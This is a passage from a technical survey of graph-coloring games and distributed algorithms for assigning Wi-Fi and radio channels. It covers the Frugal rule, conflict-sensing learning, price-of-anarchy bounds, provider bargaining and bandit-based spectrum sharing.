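The rule can fail with one color fewer. In the earlier example of the triangle with three channels, for instance, A and B keep moving together between channels 1 and 3. Choosing at random cannot separate them because their lists never have more than one entry.

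This is the usual outcome on the triangle. If the three access points start on random channels, there are 27 equally likely colorings:

- In 6 of them, all three channels differ and everybody is settled from the start.
- In 18, exactly two access points share a channel, and these two loop forever.
- In 3, all share one channel. Each then picks from the same two remaining channels, so three access points cannot all end up on different ones. Sooner or later exactly two share a channel, and the loop begins.

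The Greedy rule therefore reaches a proper coloring only if it starts with one, which happens 22% of the time.

### The Frugal rule

In *A note on the network coloring game*, Fryganiotis, Papavassiliou and Pelekis fix this with a small change called the *Frugal strategy*. Agents start with random colors. An unsettled agent then picks from the colors its neighbors have not used plus its own current color, so it may keep its color. With k ≥ Δ + 1 colors, it always has at least two to choose from, and settled agents stay settled, as before.

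On the triangle, A and B on channel 1 now each choose between channels 1 and 3. There are four equally likely outcomes: both stay, both move, only A moves, or only B moves. The last two are proper colorings, so A and B need two more rounds on average. If all three share a channel, each picks from all three channels, so the process starts again. Counting the random start as the first round, the triangle needs 2.6 rounds on average.

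The proof that the rule works on every network follows an unsettled agent over two rounds. One round is not enough, because the agent's chance of settling in it may be as low as 1/(2Δ), which shrinks as the network gets denser. Let f be the number of different colors that the agent's settled neighbors hold, so that k − f colors are still open to the agent.

1. **First round.** The agent has fewer unsettled neighbors than there are open colors, and each of these neighbors spreads its choice over at least two colors. On average they leave at least a quarter of the open colors unused. It follows that, with probability at least 1/16, the agent has at least a fifth of the open colors on its list after this round.
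2. **Second round.** With a list of that length, the agent has a chance of at least 1/(4e⁵), about 1 in 600, of picking a color that none of its neighbors picks.

Together, the two steps give every unsettled agent a chance of at least 1/(64e⁵), about 1 in 9,500, of settling within two rounds. This chance does not depend on n or Δ. The expected number of unsettled agents therefore shrinks by at least a fixed fraction every two rounds, and the time until none is left grows only with the logarithm of n. The expected number of rounds is at most

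(2/μ) · (1 + log n), where μ ≈ 0.000105.

For 1,000 agents, log n is about 6.9 and the limit is about 150,000 rounds, which would take more than two weeks at ten seconds per round. For a million agents, the limit is about 280,000 rounds, less than twice as many for a network a thousand times larger. The formula is useful for comparing networks of different sizes, but it predicts the actual time poorly. For the triangle, it gives almost 40,000 rounds instead of 2.6, because the proof uses the worst case at every step.

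Other simple methods, including one that Luby published in 1986, also color a network with Δ + 1 colors in about log n rounds. They require agents to tell their neighbors in each round whether they have a conflict, whereas Frugal agents only need to see colors. However, the theorem assumes that everybody follows the rule. It doesn't show whether an agent could settle sooner by deviating while the others follow the rule.

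### One color too few on a torus

Both rules need more colors than any agent has neighbors. *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games Using Distributed Computing Theory* (Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) studies the game near this threshold on a torus, a square grid whose opposite edges join so that every agent has exactly four neighbors. Payoffs are still 1 or 0, but agents move one at a time in *fair rounds*, in which each agent gets one turn, in an arbitrary order.

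With five colors, k = Δ + 1, so each agent moves at most once, as in the max-k-cut game. One fair round is therefore enough to reach a proper coloring.

With four colors, the neighbors can block every color. The following piece of the grid is an example:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | 4 | | |
| | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| 3 | 4 | ? | 2 | 1 |
| | 1 | 3 | 4 | |
| | | 2 | | |

The agent at the question mark has one neighbor of each color, so it has a conflict whatever it picks. Suppose it picks color 1. The agent above it also has color 1, and that agent's other three neighbors have colors 2, 3 and 4, so it has no free color either. The same happens if the agent at the question mark picks 2, 3 or 4. If all other agents on the torus are settled, this is a Nash equilibrium in which two neighbors get nothing. Hirvonen and colleagues prove that every sufficiently large torus has a starting coloring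 from which best responses never reach a proper four-coloring.

Yet a proper coloring exists. If the side of the torus is even, two colors are enough, alternating as on a chessboard. Agents that exchange messages with their neighbors can quickly find a proper four-coloring. The number of rounds they need grows like log\* n, which is roughly how many times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is tiny. If n is the number of atoms in the observable universe, log\* n is 5. With only two or three colors, the agents need a number of rounds proportional to the side of the torus.

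Agents can also take a long time to get stuck. In *On the Convergence Time in Graphical Games*, Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues (2023) show that with k ≤ Δ colors, best responses may need a number of fair rounds proportional to n. In their example, only one agent can improve at first. Its move frees a color for a stuck neighbor, whose move frees a color for the next agent, and so on through the network. If the order of turns is unlucky, each fair round advances this chain by only one step.

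### Paying agents to follow an algorithm

To avoid the frozen colorings, Hirvonen and colleagues changed the game instead of the agents. In what they call a *simulation game*, each agent earns its payoff by carrying out its part of a fast message-passing algorithm. They use a two-stage version, which any such algorithm has. The first stage gives nearby agents different temporary labels. In the second, each agent works out its color from the labels within t steps of it, where t does not depend on the size of the network.

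The game on the torus then works as follows:

1. All agents start with an empty announcement.
2. On its turn, an agent announces a label for itself and for every agent within t steps. It also announces the color that the algorithm would give it if these labels were correct.
3. It gets 1 if its labels agree with what others have already announced and no two agents close to each other share a label. Otherwise it gets 0.

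The agents have enough labels for each to extend the existing announcements without a clash, so each can get a payoff of 1 on its first turn. After one fair round, the announced colors are a possible output of the algorithm. On the torus, this output is a proper four-coloring. After this round, no agent gains by changing its announcement.

The four-color torus was therefore not hard to color. Agents got stuck because each saw only its neighbors and had no reason to help them. But the remedy requires each agent to know the network and see the announcements up to 4t + 2 steps away. Even with t = 1, that would be 84 other agents on the torus instead of 4. Somebody also has to pay the agents for correct announcements, and Hirvonen and colleagues leave open when the better coloring would be worth more than these payments.

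### Agents that sense only a conflict

Home access points often have less information than even the network coloring game assumes. A Wi-Fi signal causes interference far beyond the distance at which another device can decode it, so an access point may get interference from a neighbor it cannot identify. Firewalls can keep the two from finding each other over the internet, and some interference comes from devices such as microwave ovens, which cannot take part in any protocol. Leith and Clifford (2006), in *A Self-Managed Distributed Channel Selection Algorithm for WLANs*, therefore proposed a rule that depends only on whether there is interference on the channel the access point has just chosen.

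Leith, Clifford and colleagues, in *WLAN Channel Selection Without Communication*, describe the rule, which they call *communication-free learning*. Each access point stores a probability for each of the k channels, initially 1/k. It then repeats three steps:

1. It draws a channel at random according to its probabilities and checks for interference.
2. If the channel is clear, it sets the probability of this channel to 1 and all others to 0, so it will choose the same channel next time.
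3. If there is interference, it multiplies all its probabilities by 1 − b and adds b/(k−1) to each channel other than the one it just tried. The number b lies between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly the access point forgets an earlier success.

For example, with three channels and b = 0.1, an access point that has settled on channel 1 changes its probabilities from 1, 0 and 0 to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 when a newcomer starts to interfere there. If it keeps drawing channel 1 and the interference continues, the probability of channel 1 falls to 0.81, then to about 0.73. The access point has roughly a two-in-three chance of trying another channel within four draws. If the newcomer leaves before that, the access point stays on channel 1.

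Unlike Greedy and Frugal agents, these access points do not know their neighbors' channels, so they cannot avoid them. A searching access point can therefore pick the channel of a settled neighbor and make that neighbor search again. However, the rule does not require k ≥ Δ + 1. If a proper coloring exists, the access points find one with probability 1 and then keep it, even without synchronized clocks. The guarantee also holds when access points interfere on some channels but not on others, a pattern that Leith and colleagues measured in a real office.

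### What the guarantee costs in time

Duffy, O'Connell and Sapozhnikov (2006), in *Complexity analysis of a decentralised graph colouring algorithm*, prove the guarantee by constructing a sequence of lucky draws. The sequence starts from the agents in conflict, spreads through the network, and gives each agent its final color once its neighbors no longer need to disturb it. This takes about n steps and only a limited number of lucky draws per agent, so the sequence has a probability of at least γⁿ, for some γ between 0 and 1 that depends on k and b. If it doesn't occur, there is at least the same chance of success over the next n steps. The agents therefore succeed eventually, but the proof only bounds the wait at roughly (1/γ)ⁿ, which is exponential in n.

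The rule works even when k equals the chromatic number. Finding a proper coloring with so few colors is NP-hard, so a guarantee that the rule is fast on every network would be surprising.

Ordinary networks finish far sooner than the exponential limit. In *Decentralized Constraint Satisfaction*, Duffy, Bordenave and Leith (2011) simulated a restart after a power cut for 81 access points, using their real positions around the corner of Fifth Avenue and 59th Street in Manhattan. There were 11 overlapping channels, and closer access points had to keep their channels further apart. On average, an access point had ten others within 30 meters. For plain coloring with 81 agents, 11 channels and b = 0.1, their theorem gives a limit with more than 330 digits. In 12,000 simulated runs, the median was 21 steps, and 95% of runs finished within 98. At ten seconds per step, which they had found feasible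 in the laboratory, the median run would take less than four minutes, and 95% of runs would finish within about 16 minutes.

Leith and colleagues looked for the causes of this speed by simulating access points at random positions in a square. They compared the rule with a simpler one in which an access point discards its memory after a conflict and picks any channel with equal probability. With 30 access points and the fewest channels that allowed a proper coloring, the rule with memory was about 10,000 times faster. Values of b between 0.1 and 0.3 worked best across different networks, so owners would not have to tune b.

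Spare channels also reduced the average time, by a factor of more than ten with 25% more channels than the chromatic number and by a factor of almost a hundred with 50% more. One reason is that the number of proper colorings grows at least exponentially with the number of extra channels, so the access points have many more ways to succeed.

If there are too few channels for a proper coloring, the access points never stop searching. Leith and colleagues make some of them wait in this case. An access point without a clear channel tries one only with a certain probability, which rises by 0.01 per step and drops to 15% of its value after each conflict. An access point that finds a clear channel keeps using it until interference returns. They tested this on a network of 26 access points that needs five channels. With a single channel, and assuming that any interference ruins the transmission,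 the original rule delivered no data because every access point transmitted all the time. With waiting, some access points got data through while others were silent.

### A version with a proven speed

In *Fast, Responsive Decentralised Graph Colouring*, Checco and Leith (2014) wanted a rule that requires agents to sense only conflicts but has a useful time limit when there are more than Δ channels. They compared existing rules by how a settled agent reacts when a conflict appears on its channel. The last row of the table shows the rule they proposed.

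| Reaction to a new conflict | Adapts to newcomers | Proven or estimated limit on the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any channel at random | Yes | Exponential in n |
| Gradually shift probability to other channels | Yes | Exponential in n |
| Keep the channel forever | No | Proportional to log n |
| Keep the channel until the next reset | Yes | Proportional to n log n, or log n if Δ stays bounded |

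The first rule is slow because searching agents often pick a settled agent's channel, which makes that agent start searching again. Suppose n agents all interfere with each other, there are n channels, and only two agents are still searching. Only two channels are free, so a random pick usually conflicts with a settled agent. This problem disappears if settled agents never react to conflicts, but then two settled agents with the same channel could stay in conflict forever if they later become neighbors.

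In Checco and Leith's scheme, searching agents pick each channel with equal probability. An agent locks its channel as soon as it finds one without a conflict, then ignores all conflicts until the next reset. At a reset, it checks its channel again and resumes the search if there is a conflict. Resets are at least Δ + 1 rounds apart.

An agent's neighbors always leave at least one channel free, so a searching agent has at least a 1/(Δ+1) chance of locking in each round. Over Δ+1 rounds, its chance of locking is more than 63%. Some agents lose their lock at the resets, but Checco and Leith prove that the gains between resets outweigh these losses. The number of resets until every agent is settled grows with log n. If the resets are Δ+1 rounds apart, the total time is proportional to (Δ+1) log n, which gives both limits in the table. An agent does not need to know Δ, since it can wait k rounds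 between resets, and k is at least Δ+1 whenever the theorem applies.

The case where all n agents interfere and have n channels also shows how much not seeing colors slows agents down. Two Frugal agents in the last remaining conflict would both see the one free channel and need two rounds on average to separate. An agent that senses only conflicts has to guess which of the n channels is free, which takes n rounds on average even if all the other agents stay locked.

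## Channel spacing, selfish providers and learning in radio networks

In most of the games so far, neighbors disturb each other only if they share a channel. However, the 11 channels in the 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi band partly overlap, so an access point on channel 1 also disturbs a neighbor on channel 2. In real networks, one company may also own many access points, a device may have several radios, and some channels work better than others. These details change which colorings are stable and how much welfare a network can lose.

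### Payoffs that depend on spacing

Graph theorists have two standard ways to require some distance between channels. In an *L(p,q)-labeling*, neighbors must be at least p channels apart, and agents two steps apart must be at least q channels apart. Suppose A, B and C form a row, with p = 2 and q = 1. They need four channels, with A on 3, B on 1 and C on 4, for instance. With only three, if B takes channel 1, for example, then only channel 3 remains for both A and C, which must differ. In a *T-coloring*, the channels of neighbors may not differ by any number in a set T. With T = {0, 1}, neighbors cannot use the same channel or adjacent ones.

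Both definitions only separate acceptable colorings from unacceptable ones. In the game of Kliemann and colleagues, a larger distance can be worth more:

payoff of v = sum of f(|c(v) − c(w)|) over all neighbors w of v.

The function f is nonnegative and concave, so each further step of spacing adds no more than the step before. The basic game is the special case where f(0) = 0 and all other values are 1. An edge is still worth the same to the agents at both ends, so the total value of all edges is a potential function, and an equilibrium always exists.

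Kun and colleagues had suggested two versions for future study. Under *distance payoff*, f(x) = x, so neighbors want their channels to be as far apart as possible. Under *cyclic payoff*, f(x) = min(x, k − x), which places the channels on a circle where channel k is next to channel 1.

### The splitting argument

In the basic game, averaging over all k colors limits the price of anarchy to k/(k−1). Kliemann and colleagues average over a few well-chosen channels instead. Let f\* be the highest value an edge can have. They look for weights λ₁, …, λₖ, none of them negative, such that for every channel p that a neighbor might use,

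λ₁ · f(|1 − p|) + … + λₖ · f(|k − p|) ≥ f\*.

If such weights exist, the price of anarchy is at most their sum. The weights are called a *splitting* of that sum. The old bound is the case where every channel has weight 1/(k−1).

For four channels on a circle, f\* = 2, the value of two opposite channels. Channels 1 and 3 get weight 1 each, and channels 2 and 4 get none. The condition then holds for every channel a neighbor can have:

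| Neighbor's channel | Value of the edge if the agent picks 1 | Value if the agent picks 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For an agent with d neighbors, the payoffs from the two choices therefore add up to 2d, so at least one of them is d or more. For example, if an agent's five neighbors are on channels 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, it gets 4 from channel 1 and 6 from channel 3. In an equilibrium every agent gets at least d, and no agent can get more than 2d, so the price of anarchy is at most 2.

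The ring of four access points shows that this bound is exact. With A and B on channel 1 and C and D on channel 3, each access point has a payoff of 2 and would still get 2 on any other channel. If channels 1 and 3 alternated around the ring, each would get 4. The same construction works for every even number of channels, so adding channels doesn't reduce the worst-case loss, although it does in the basic game.

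The distance payoff also has a bound of 2, with weight 1 on each end of the band. A neighbor on channel p is p − 1 away from channel 1 and k − p away from channel k, and these add up to k − 1, the largest possible distance. A network can lose half its welfare even when no neighbors share a channel. If the ring of four has channels 1, 2, 3 and 2, each access point gets 2 and none gains by moving, but alternating channels 1 and 3 would give each of them 4.

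Kliemann and colleagues prove a bound of 2 for every concave f that never decreases or that reaches its maximum at a distance of at most k/2, rounded down. For the remaining concave functions, whose best distance is more than half the band but less than all of it, they prove a bound of 3. Long distances are harder to guarantee because an agent can always stay within half the band of all its neighbors by picking the middle channel, but it can't always get far away from all of them. The true limit may be lower than 3. Their computer search found splittings with a sum of 2.5 for every k up to 100, but they have no general proof.

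The argument can also give a better bound for a particular f. Suppose interference on the 11 Wi-Fi channels falls linearly with channel separation and disappears at five channels apart, so f(x) = min(x, 5). Weights of 1/2 on channels 1, 6 and 11 satisfy the condition, because the values of f for the distances from any channel to these three add up to 10. The price of anarchy is then at most 1.5, the same as in the basic game with three separate channels.

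Finding an equilibrium under distance payoff is no harder than in the basic game with two colors. Schink showed in 2014 that replacing color 2 with channel k in any stable two-coloring gives an equilibrium. This method takes at most m improving moves, regardless of the number of channels. A similar shortcut works for cyclic payoff if k is even, but nobody has found one for odd k.

### Providers with many access points

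In *On Spectrum Sharing Games*, Halldórsson, Halpern, Li and Mirrokni make the service providers the players. A provider may own many access points, and its payoff is the number of users they serve. An access point may use a channel only if no interfering access point is using it. If no channel is free, the access point does not transmit and adds nothing to the provider's payoff.

In an equilibrium, no silent access point has a free channel. With a single channel, the active access points form a *maximal independent set*, meaning that no two of them interfere and no other could join without interfering. The planner tries to choose the access points that serve the most users in total, a problem much like the maximum-service version of frequency assignment.

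The order of arrival can matter a lot. Suppose one access point interferes with five others, which don't interfere with each other. If the one in the middle gets the only channel first, the other five stay silent, although all five could have worked at once. This is the worst case when transmission ranges are equal, because with six around the middle, two would be at most 60 degrees apart as seen from it, and so close enough to interfere with each other. Each active access point can therefore block at most five others that could have worked together, and the price of anarchy is 5.

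Trade between providers can repair this. If two of the silent access points together serve more users than the one in the middle, their owners can pay it to switch off. The other three can then join as well. In Li, in *Wireless Networking with Selfish Agents*, the price of anarchy depends on which such bargains are possible:

| Transmission power | Users | Without bargaining | With bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
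| Equal | Spread evenly | 5 | 3, if two access points can buy out one |
| Equal | Spread unevenly | Unlimited | 5, if one can buy out several |
| Unequal | Spread evenly | Unlimited | Between 7 and 9, if one can buy out several |
| Unequal | Spread unevenly | Unlimited | Unlimited for any fixed number of buyers and sellers |

The figures are for one channel. Adding channels never lowers them and raises them by less than 1. An example explains the second row. If the access point in the middle would serve 1,000 users and the five around it one user each, the five can take the channel first, and the network then serves 5 users instead of 1,000. The middle one has to buy out all five at once, because a deal with only some of them would leave it blocked. In the last row, bargains of a fixed size are not enough, but Li reports that bargains among all access points within a large enough area bring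 the price of anarchy close to 1.

These losses are far larger than in the basic game, where conflicts reduce a payoff gradually, because here a single interfering neighbor stops an access point from transmitting. The model therefore suits networks where interference is strictly forbidden better than home Wi-Fi, where neighbors on the same channel take turns and share its capacity.

### Devices with several radios

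A device with two radios can use two channels at once. Félegyházi and colleagues analyzed this case as a game in 2007, and Wu, Zhong and Qiao built on it in their 2010 paper *Strong-Incentive, High-Throughput Channel Assignment for Noncooperative Wireless Networks*. Each player is a pair of devices that want to exchange data, and in the 2007 version all pairs have the same number of radios. All pairs interfere with one another, so the conflict graph is complete. Radios on the same channel equally share its throughput, the amount of data it carries per second.

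In equilibrium the radios are spread almost evenly across the channels. Suppose three pairs each have a radio on channel 1 and only one pair has a radio on channel 2. At least two of the pairs on channel 1 have no radio on channel 2, and any of these could raise its share from 1/3 to 1/2 by moving its radio there. Such moves continue until the numbers of radios on any two channels differ by at most one. If a channel carries the same total traffic however many radios share it, and there are enough radios to occupy every channel, this equilibrium uses all the available capacity.

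An equilibrium can still be unfair. Suppose there are four pairs with two radios each and six channels that carry 1 unit each. Pair A has channels 3 and 4 to itself, pair B has channels 5 and 6, and C and D share channels 1 and 2. A and B get 2 units each, while C and D get 1. Neither C nor D gains by moving alone, since every other channel already has a radio on it. But if C switches from channel 2 to channel 3 while D switches from channel 1 to channel 5, each has one channel to itself and half of another, and all four pairs get 1.5.

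Félegyházi and colleagues found that equilibria that resist coalitions are fair, and in this example the unfair equilibrium fails because C and D can cooperate. But exactly equal payoffs are not always possible. With three pairs and four channels, the most even equilibrium gives two pairs 1.5 each and the third 1, and no coalition can make all its members strictly better off.

On many real channels, total throughput falls as more radios compete, so selfish use becomes wasteful. Suppose pairs A and B have two radios each and share two channels, and a channel carries 1 unit for one radio but a total of 0.9 for two. If each pair used one radio on its own channel, both would get 1. But A can add its second radio to B's channel and get 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. B then does the same on A's channel, and both end up with 0.9. Neither pair gains by withdrawing a radio, since that would halve its throughput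 to 0.45.

### Payments that cancel the incentive to grab channels

Wu, Zhong and Qiao add a payment in virtual money to an administrator. The devices first compute a target assignment with the highest total throughput. Every pair gets one channel. If channels are left over, pairs with unused radios take them, and if there are too few channels, each additional pair joins the channel where it does the least damage. The payment then has three parts:

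payment = value of the pair's own throughput + β · (its distance from the target − the average distance of the others) − ε.

The distance counts how many radios the pair uses on each channel above or below the target, and β and ε are positive numbers, with ε very small. A pair's payoff is the value of its throughput minus the payment. The throughput cancels out, which leaves

payoff = ε − β · (its distance from the target − the average distance of the others).

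A pair can influence only its own distance, so following the target is its best choice whatever the others do, which is a stronger guarantee than a Nash equilibrium gives. In the example with two channels, let β = 1 and ε = 0.01. If A adds a radio on B's channel, its throughput rises by 0.45 but its payment rises by 1.45, so its payoff falls from 0.01 to −0.99. B receives a bonus of 1 for the disturbance.

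In simulations with 12 channels, the scheme reached the maximum throughput of 12 Mbit/s with eight pairs. With 20 pairs, it beat the ordinary equilibrium by 1.83 Mbit/s when crowding reduced throughput on every channel, and by 0.66 Mbit/s when crowding reduced it on only four. The target may favor some pairs, so Wu and colleagues also let the pairs take turns in each other's places. In their test with 20 pairs, all pairs had the same average throughput after every 20 stages.

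However, the payments take away nearly all the value of using the network, and the administrator has to know how much each pair values throughput and observe where its radios are.

The scheme also fails if some radios can't use every channel and owners can lie about it. Wu and colleagues prove this with two pairs, A and B, and two channels. If both pairs can use both channels, the target might put A on channel 1 and B on channel 2. But if A can use only channel 2 and claims it can use both, the best assignment puts A on channel 2 and B on channel 1. The payment rule depends only on claims and choices, which look the same in both situations, so it can't make channel 2 the best choice for B in the first and channel 1 the best in the second. Wu and colleagues restore the result by assuming that each device has only one radio, most pairs can use all channels, and every pair proves its claims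 by sending a test signal on each channel.

All of this requires every radio to be within range of every other. In a larger area, distant pairs could reuse the same channel, and even computing the target would be difficult.

### Negotiation between providers

Providers that can't charge each other may still be able to negotiate. De la Hoz, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues tested this with a mediator in *Multi-Agent Nonlinear Negotiation for Wi-Fi Channel Assignment* (2017). In most experiments, two providers each owned half of the access points. The mediator first assigns every access point a random channel, then repeatedly proposes a new channel for one random access point. It keeps each change only if both providers vote to accept it.

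They compared two ways of voting. A *hill-climber* accepts a proposal only if its own payoff doesn't fall. An *annealer* also accepts some losses, with probability

e^(−loss/τ),

where the "temperature" τ falls to zero during the negotiation. If the loss equals τ, an annealer accepts 37% of the time, and if τ has since dropped to a fifth of the loss, it accepts less than 1% of the time. Early concessions help the providers escape assignments that no single change can improve for both.

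The tests covered 400 random networks and ten versions of the university floor with 26 access points. The comparison methods included the usual Wi-Fi rule, where each access point picks the least congested channel, and a central optimizer with complete information. In the random networks, both kinds of negotiators beat the usual rule. Annealers did best overall there, with up to about 10% more welfare than the central optimizer in the largest networks. On the university floor, annealers and the optimizer were nearly equal, with the optimizer slightly ahead in the two most crowded cases.

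Dividing the network among more providers reduced the average payoff only slightly. In one network with 50 access points and 250 clients, it fell from 0.548 with one provider to 0.538 with two and 0.521 with ten, on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results depend on how the providers vote, and an annealer makes concessions that a selfish provider might prefer its rival to make. De la Hoz and colleagues did not test providers that vote dishonestly to influence the outcome, and left this question for later work.

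### Learning which channels are good

In the models so far, agents know what each channel is worth to them. In practice, channel quality varies over time and from place to place, and an agent learns about a channel only by using it. The agent therefore faces a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. Time spent testing poor channels is lost, but an agent that stops testing too early may miss the best one.

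Didi and Cohen (2025), in *Distributed Learning in Markovian Restless Bandits over Interference Graphs for Stable Spectrum Sharing*, study cells in a wireless network that have to learn which channels are good while avoiding their neighbors' channels. If two neighboring cells use the same channel, both get nothing. Otherwise, a cell's data rate moves at random between a limited number of levels, with an unknown average that differs by cell and channel. The rates are *restless*, meaning a channel's rate keeps changing while the cell is using another channel.

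The notion of stability comes from Gale and Shapley's 1962 theory of matching. An assignment is stable if no two neighbors share a channel and if any channel a cell would prefer to its own is already used by a neighbor with a higher average rate on it. As in a Nash equilibrium, no cell prefers a channel that its neighbors leave free, but the rule also determines which cell gets a channel that several neighbors want.

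If the averages are known, a simple procedure finds a stable assignment. It goes through all combinations of cell and channel from the highest rate to the lowest and assigns the channel if the cell has none yet and no neighbor holds it. Didi and Cohen give an example with five cells and these average rates in Mbit/s:

| Channel | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
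| 1 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 10 |

Cell 1 interferes with cells 2, 3 and 4, and cells 3 and 4 interfere with each other.

1. Cell 4 has the highest rate, 70, and gets channel 3.
2. Cell 3 also wants channel 3, but its neighbor cell 4 has it.
3. Cell 2 gets channel 3 as well, because it doesn't interfere with cell 4.
4. Cell 5 gets channel 2.
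5. Cell 1 gets channel 1.
6. Cell 3 tries channel 1, but its neighbor cell 1 has it.
7. Cell 3 gets channel 2, with a rate of only 10.

The total rate is 215. It would be 225 if cell 3 had channel 3 and cell 4 had channel 2, but that assignment is not stable, because cell 4 has the better claim to channel 3. Finding the highest total is NP-hard in general, which is one reason Didi and Cohen aim for stability instead.

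Their algorithm, SMILE, has to find the stable assignment without knowing the averages. It alternates between three phases:

- **Exploration.** A cell samples any channel on which it has too few measurements. The required number grows with the logarithm of time, and it is larger when two average rates are close, since they are then harder to tell apart. Because the rates are restless, the cell first waits until the channel returns to the level it last saw there. It can then treat its separate visits as one continuous record.
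- **Allocation.** The cells carry out the procedure above with their estimates. Each one waits before it transmits, and a higher estimated rate means a shorter wait. The cell with the best claim therefore transmits first, and its neighbors hear that the channel is busy.
- **Exploitation.** The cells use their assigned channels for a period that becomes four times longer each time, so they spend less and less of their time on testing.

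Didi and Cohen measure performance by *regret*, the total data lost compared with using the true stable assignment from the start. They prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of time, so the average loss per slot goes to zero. Between slot 1,000 and slot 1,000,000, for example, the logarithm only doubles. The constant in the bound can be very large if average rates are close together.

In simulations with up to 100 cells and 100 channels, SMILE quickly approached the total rate of the stable assignment. It also had lower regret than three earlier algorithms for restless channels. But the stable assignment does not achieve the highest possible total rate. In the smallest simulation, with three cells and five channels, its total rate is 205, while the given averages allow 225.

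SMILE also needs more cooperation than the rules for home access points that sense only conflicts. Each cell must tell all others when it has finished exploring and must report its rates honestly. A selfish cell could claim a channel ahead of a neighbor with a higher rate by shortening its own wait.

### What a conflict graph leaves out

A conflict graph needs a cutoff below which interference doesn't count. Suppose an access point tolerates up to 1 unit of interference, and four distant transmitters on its channel contribute 0.4 each. None is strong enough alone to create an edge, so the graph shows no conflict, but their total of 1.6 exceeds the limit by 60%.

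*Database-assisted Distributed Spectrum Sharing* (2013) avoids the cutoff by adding up the interference from all other access points on the same channel. An access point's throughput is

B · log₂(1 + signal / (noise + total interference)),

where B is the width of the channel. The averaging argument still works. If an access point can choose among three channels, at least one of them carries no more than a third of the interference it would face if everybody else used the same channel. In equilibrium its throughput is therefore at least what it would get with that third. In simulations, the equilibria that the access points reached lost less than 8% compared with the best assignment.

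Equilibria exist even if access points have different powers and the stronger one disturbs the weaker one more. Suppose interference depends only on the sender's power and the distance. If we multiply the interference each access point receives by its own power, the scaled interference between any two is the same in both directions. This scaling doesn't change which channel is best for each access point, so the potential function for weighted edges still applies.

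Movement is harder to model because it makes edges appear and disappear. Chen and Arora (2025), in *MiLAAP*, study moving devices that switch between channels in a short repeating pattern. Each device listens to the channels around it, and a neural network predicts which channels will be occupied next and which neighbors are about to enter or leave its range. With eight channels and patterns of four steps, the predictions were almost 100% accurate, and a device needed eight time slots to adapt when a neighbor changed its pattern. The method assumes that there are more channels than interfering neighbors and that a device can learn its neighbors' patterns faster than neighbors come and go.

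## Keeping the number of channels small

So far, an agent's payoff has depended on interference but not on how many channels the whole network uses. If an agent gets 1 for having no conflict and 0 otherwise, giving every agent its own color is an equilibrium, even when fewer colors would be enough to avoid conflict. An operator that pays for each frequency, or has to fit all its traffic into a few time slots, would want to use fewer colors.

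Panagopoulou and Spirakis (2008), in *A Game Theoretic Approach for Efficient Graph Coloring*, encourage selfish agents to use few colors by rewarding them for sharing one. Each of the n agents chooses among n colors. An agent gets 0 if a neighbor has the same color. Otherwise it gets the number of agents in the network with its color, including itself, so it wants the most popular color that none of its neighbors has. Panagopoulou and Spirakis used the game mainly to describe a coloring algorithm, but Escoffier, Gourvès and Monnot, in *Strategic Coloring of a Graph*, give a case where users might have such payoffs. Users send data along fixed paths, and two users whose paths overlap can't share a time slot. If the network serves the slots from most to least crowded, each user does best in the most crowded slot it can use without a conflict.

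### Why improving moves lead to a proper coloring

Every equilibrium is a proper coloring. If two neighbors share a color, the n agents use at most n − 1 colors, so at least one color is unused. Either neighbor could switch to an unused color and raise its payoff from 0 to 1.

Suppose the agents start from a proper coloring, such as one color each, and move one at a time. An agent that leaves a color with b agents for a color with a agents gains a + 1 − b. The potential function is half the sum of the squared group sizes:

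Φ = ½ · (n₁² + n₂² + … ), where nᵢ is the number of agents with color i.

The move changes Φ by ½ · [(a+1)² − a² + (b−1)² − b²], which also equals a + 1 − b. Φ is therefore an exact potential function, as in the basic game, and every improving move raises it by at least 1.

Let α be the size of the largest *conflict-free set*, a set of agents in which no two interfere. No color can have more than α agents, so Φ lies between n/2 and nα/2, and the agents reach an equilibrium after at most n(α−1)/2 moves. If every pair of agents interferes with the same fixed probability, α grows only logarithmically with n, and the maximum number of moves is roughly n log n.

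Improving moves never bring a new color into use, because an agent alone on a color gets a payoff of only 1. A planner can therefore compute a good coloring and then let the agents improve it, and the number of colors will not increase.

### How many colors an equilibrium can use

Escoffier and colleagues show how badly this can go with a network of 8 agents and 13 edges. The agents are in two rows, A1 to A4 and B1 to B4. Every agent in row A interferes with every agent in row B, except for the pairs A1 and B1, A2 and B2, and A3 and B3. Two colors are enough, one per row, and each agent then gets a payoff of 4.

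But suppose A1 and B1 have color 1, A2 and B2 have color 2, A3 and B3 have color 3, A4 has color 4 and B4 has color 5. The first six agents get 2 each, and A4 and B4 get 1. A4 has a neighbor on every other color, so it can't gain by moving, and neither can B4. A1 could join A4, but it would still get 2, and each of the remaining colors has one of its neighbors. The same goes for the other five agents, so this is an equilibrium with five colors.

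Panagopoulou and Spirakis proved the first four upper limits below on the number of colors in any equilibrium, and Escoffier and colleagues added the last. ω is the size of the largest group in which all agents interfere with each other, and χ is the chromatic number. The last limit applies only when χ is at least 2.

| Limit on the number of colors | Reason | Value for the 8 agents |
|---|---|---|
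| Δ + 1 | An agent with the rarest color has a neighbor of every other color, or it would switch | 5 |
| (n + ω)/2 | Agents that are alone on their colors must all interfere with each other, and every other color has at least two agents | 5 |
| n − α + 1 | A largest conflict-free set leaves out at least as many agents as there are colors, minus one | 5 |
| (1 + √(1 + 8m))/2 | Any two colors in use have at least one edge between them | 5.6 |
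| (χ + 1)/2 + √(m − (χ² − 1)/4) | Any two colors with several agents each have at least two edges between them | 5 |

A tighter version of the first limit counts neighbors only for agents that have a neighbor with at least as many neighbors as they do. If one access point interferes with five others that don't interfere with each other, the simple version allows six colors and the tighter version allows two.

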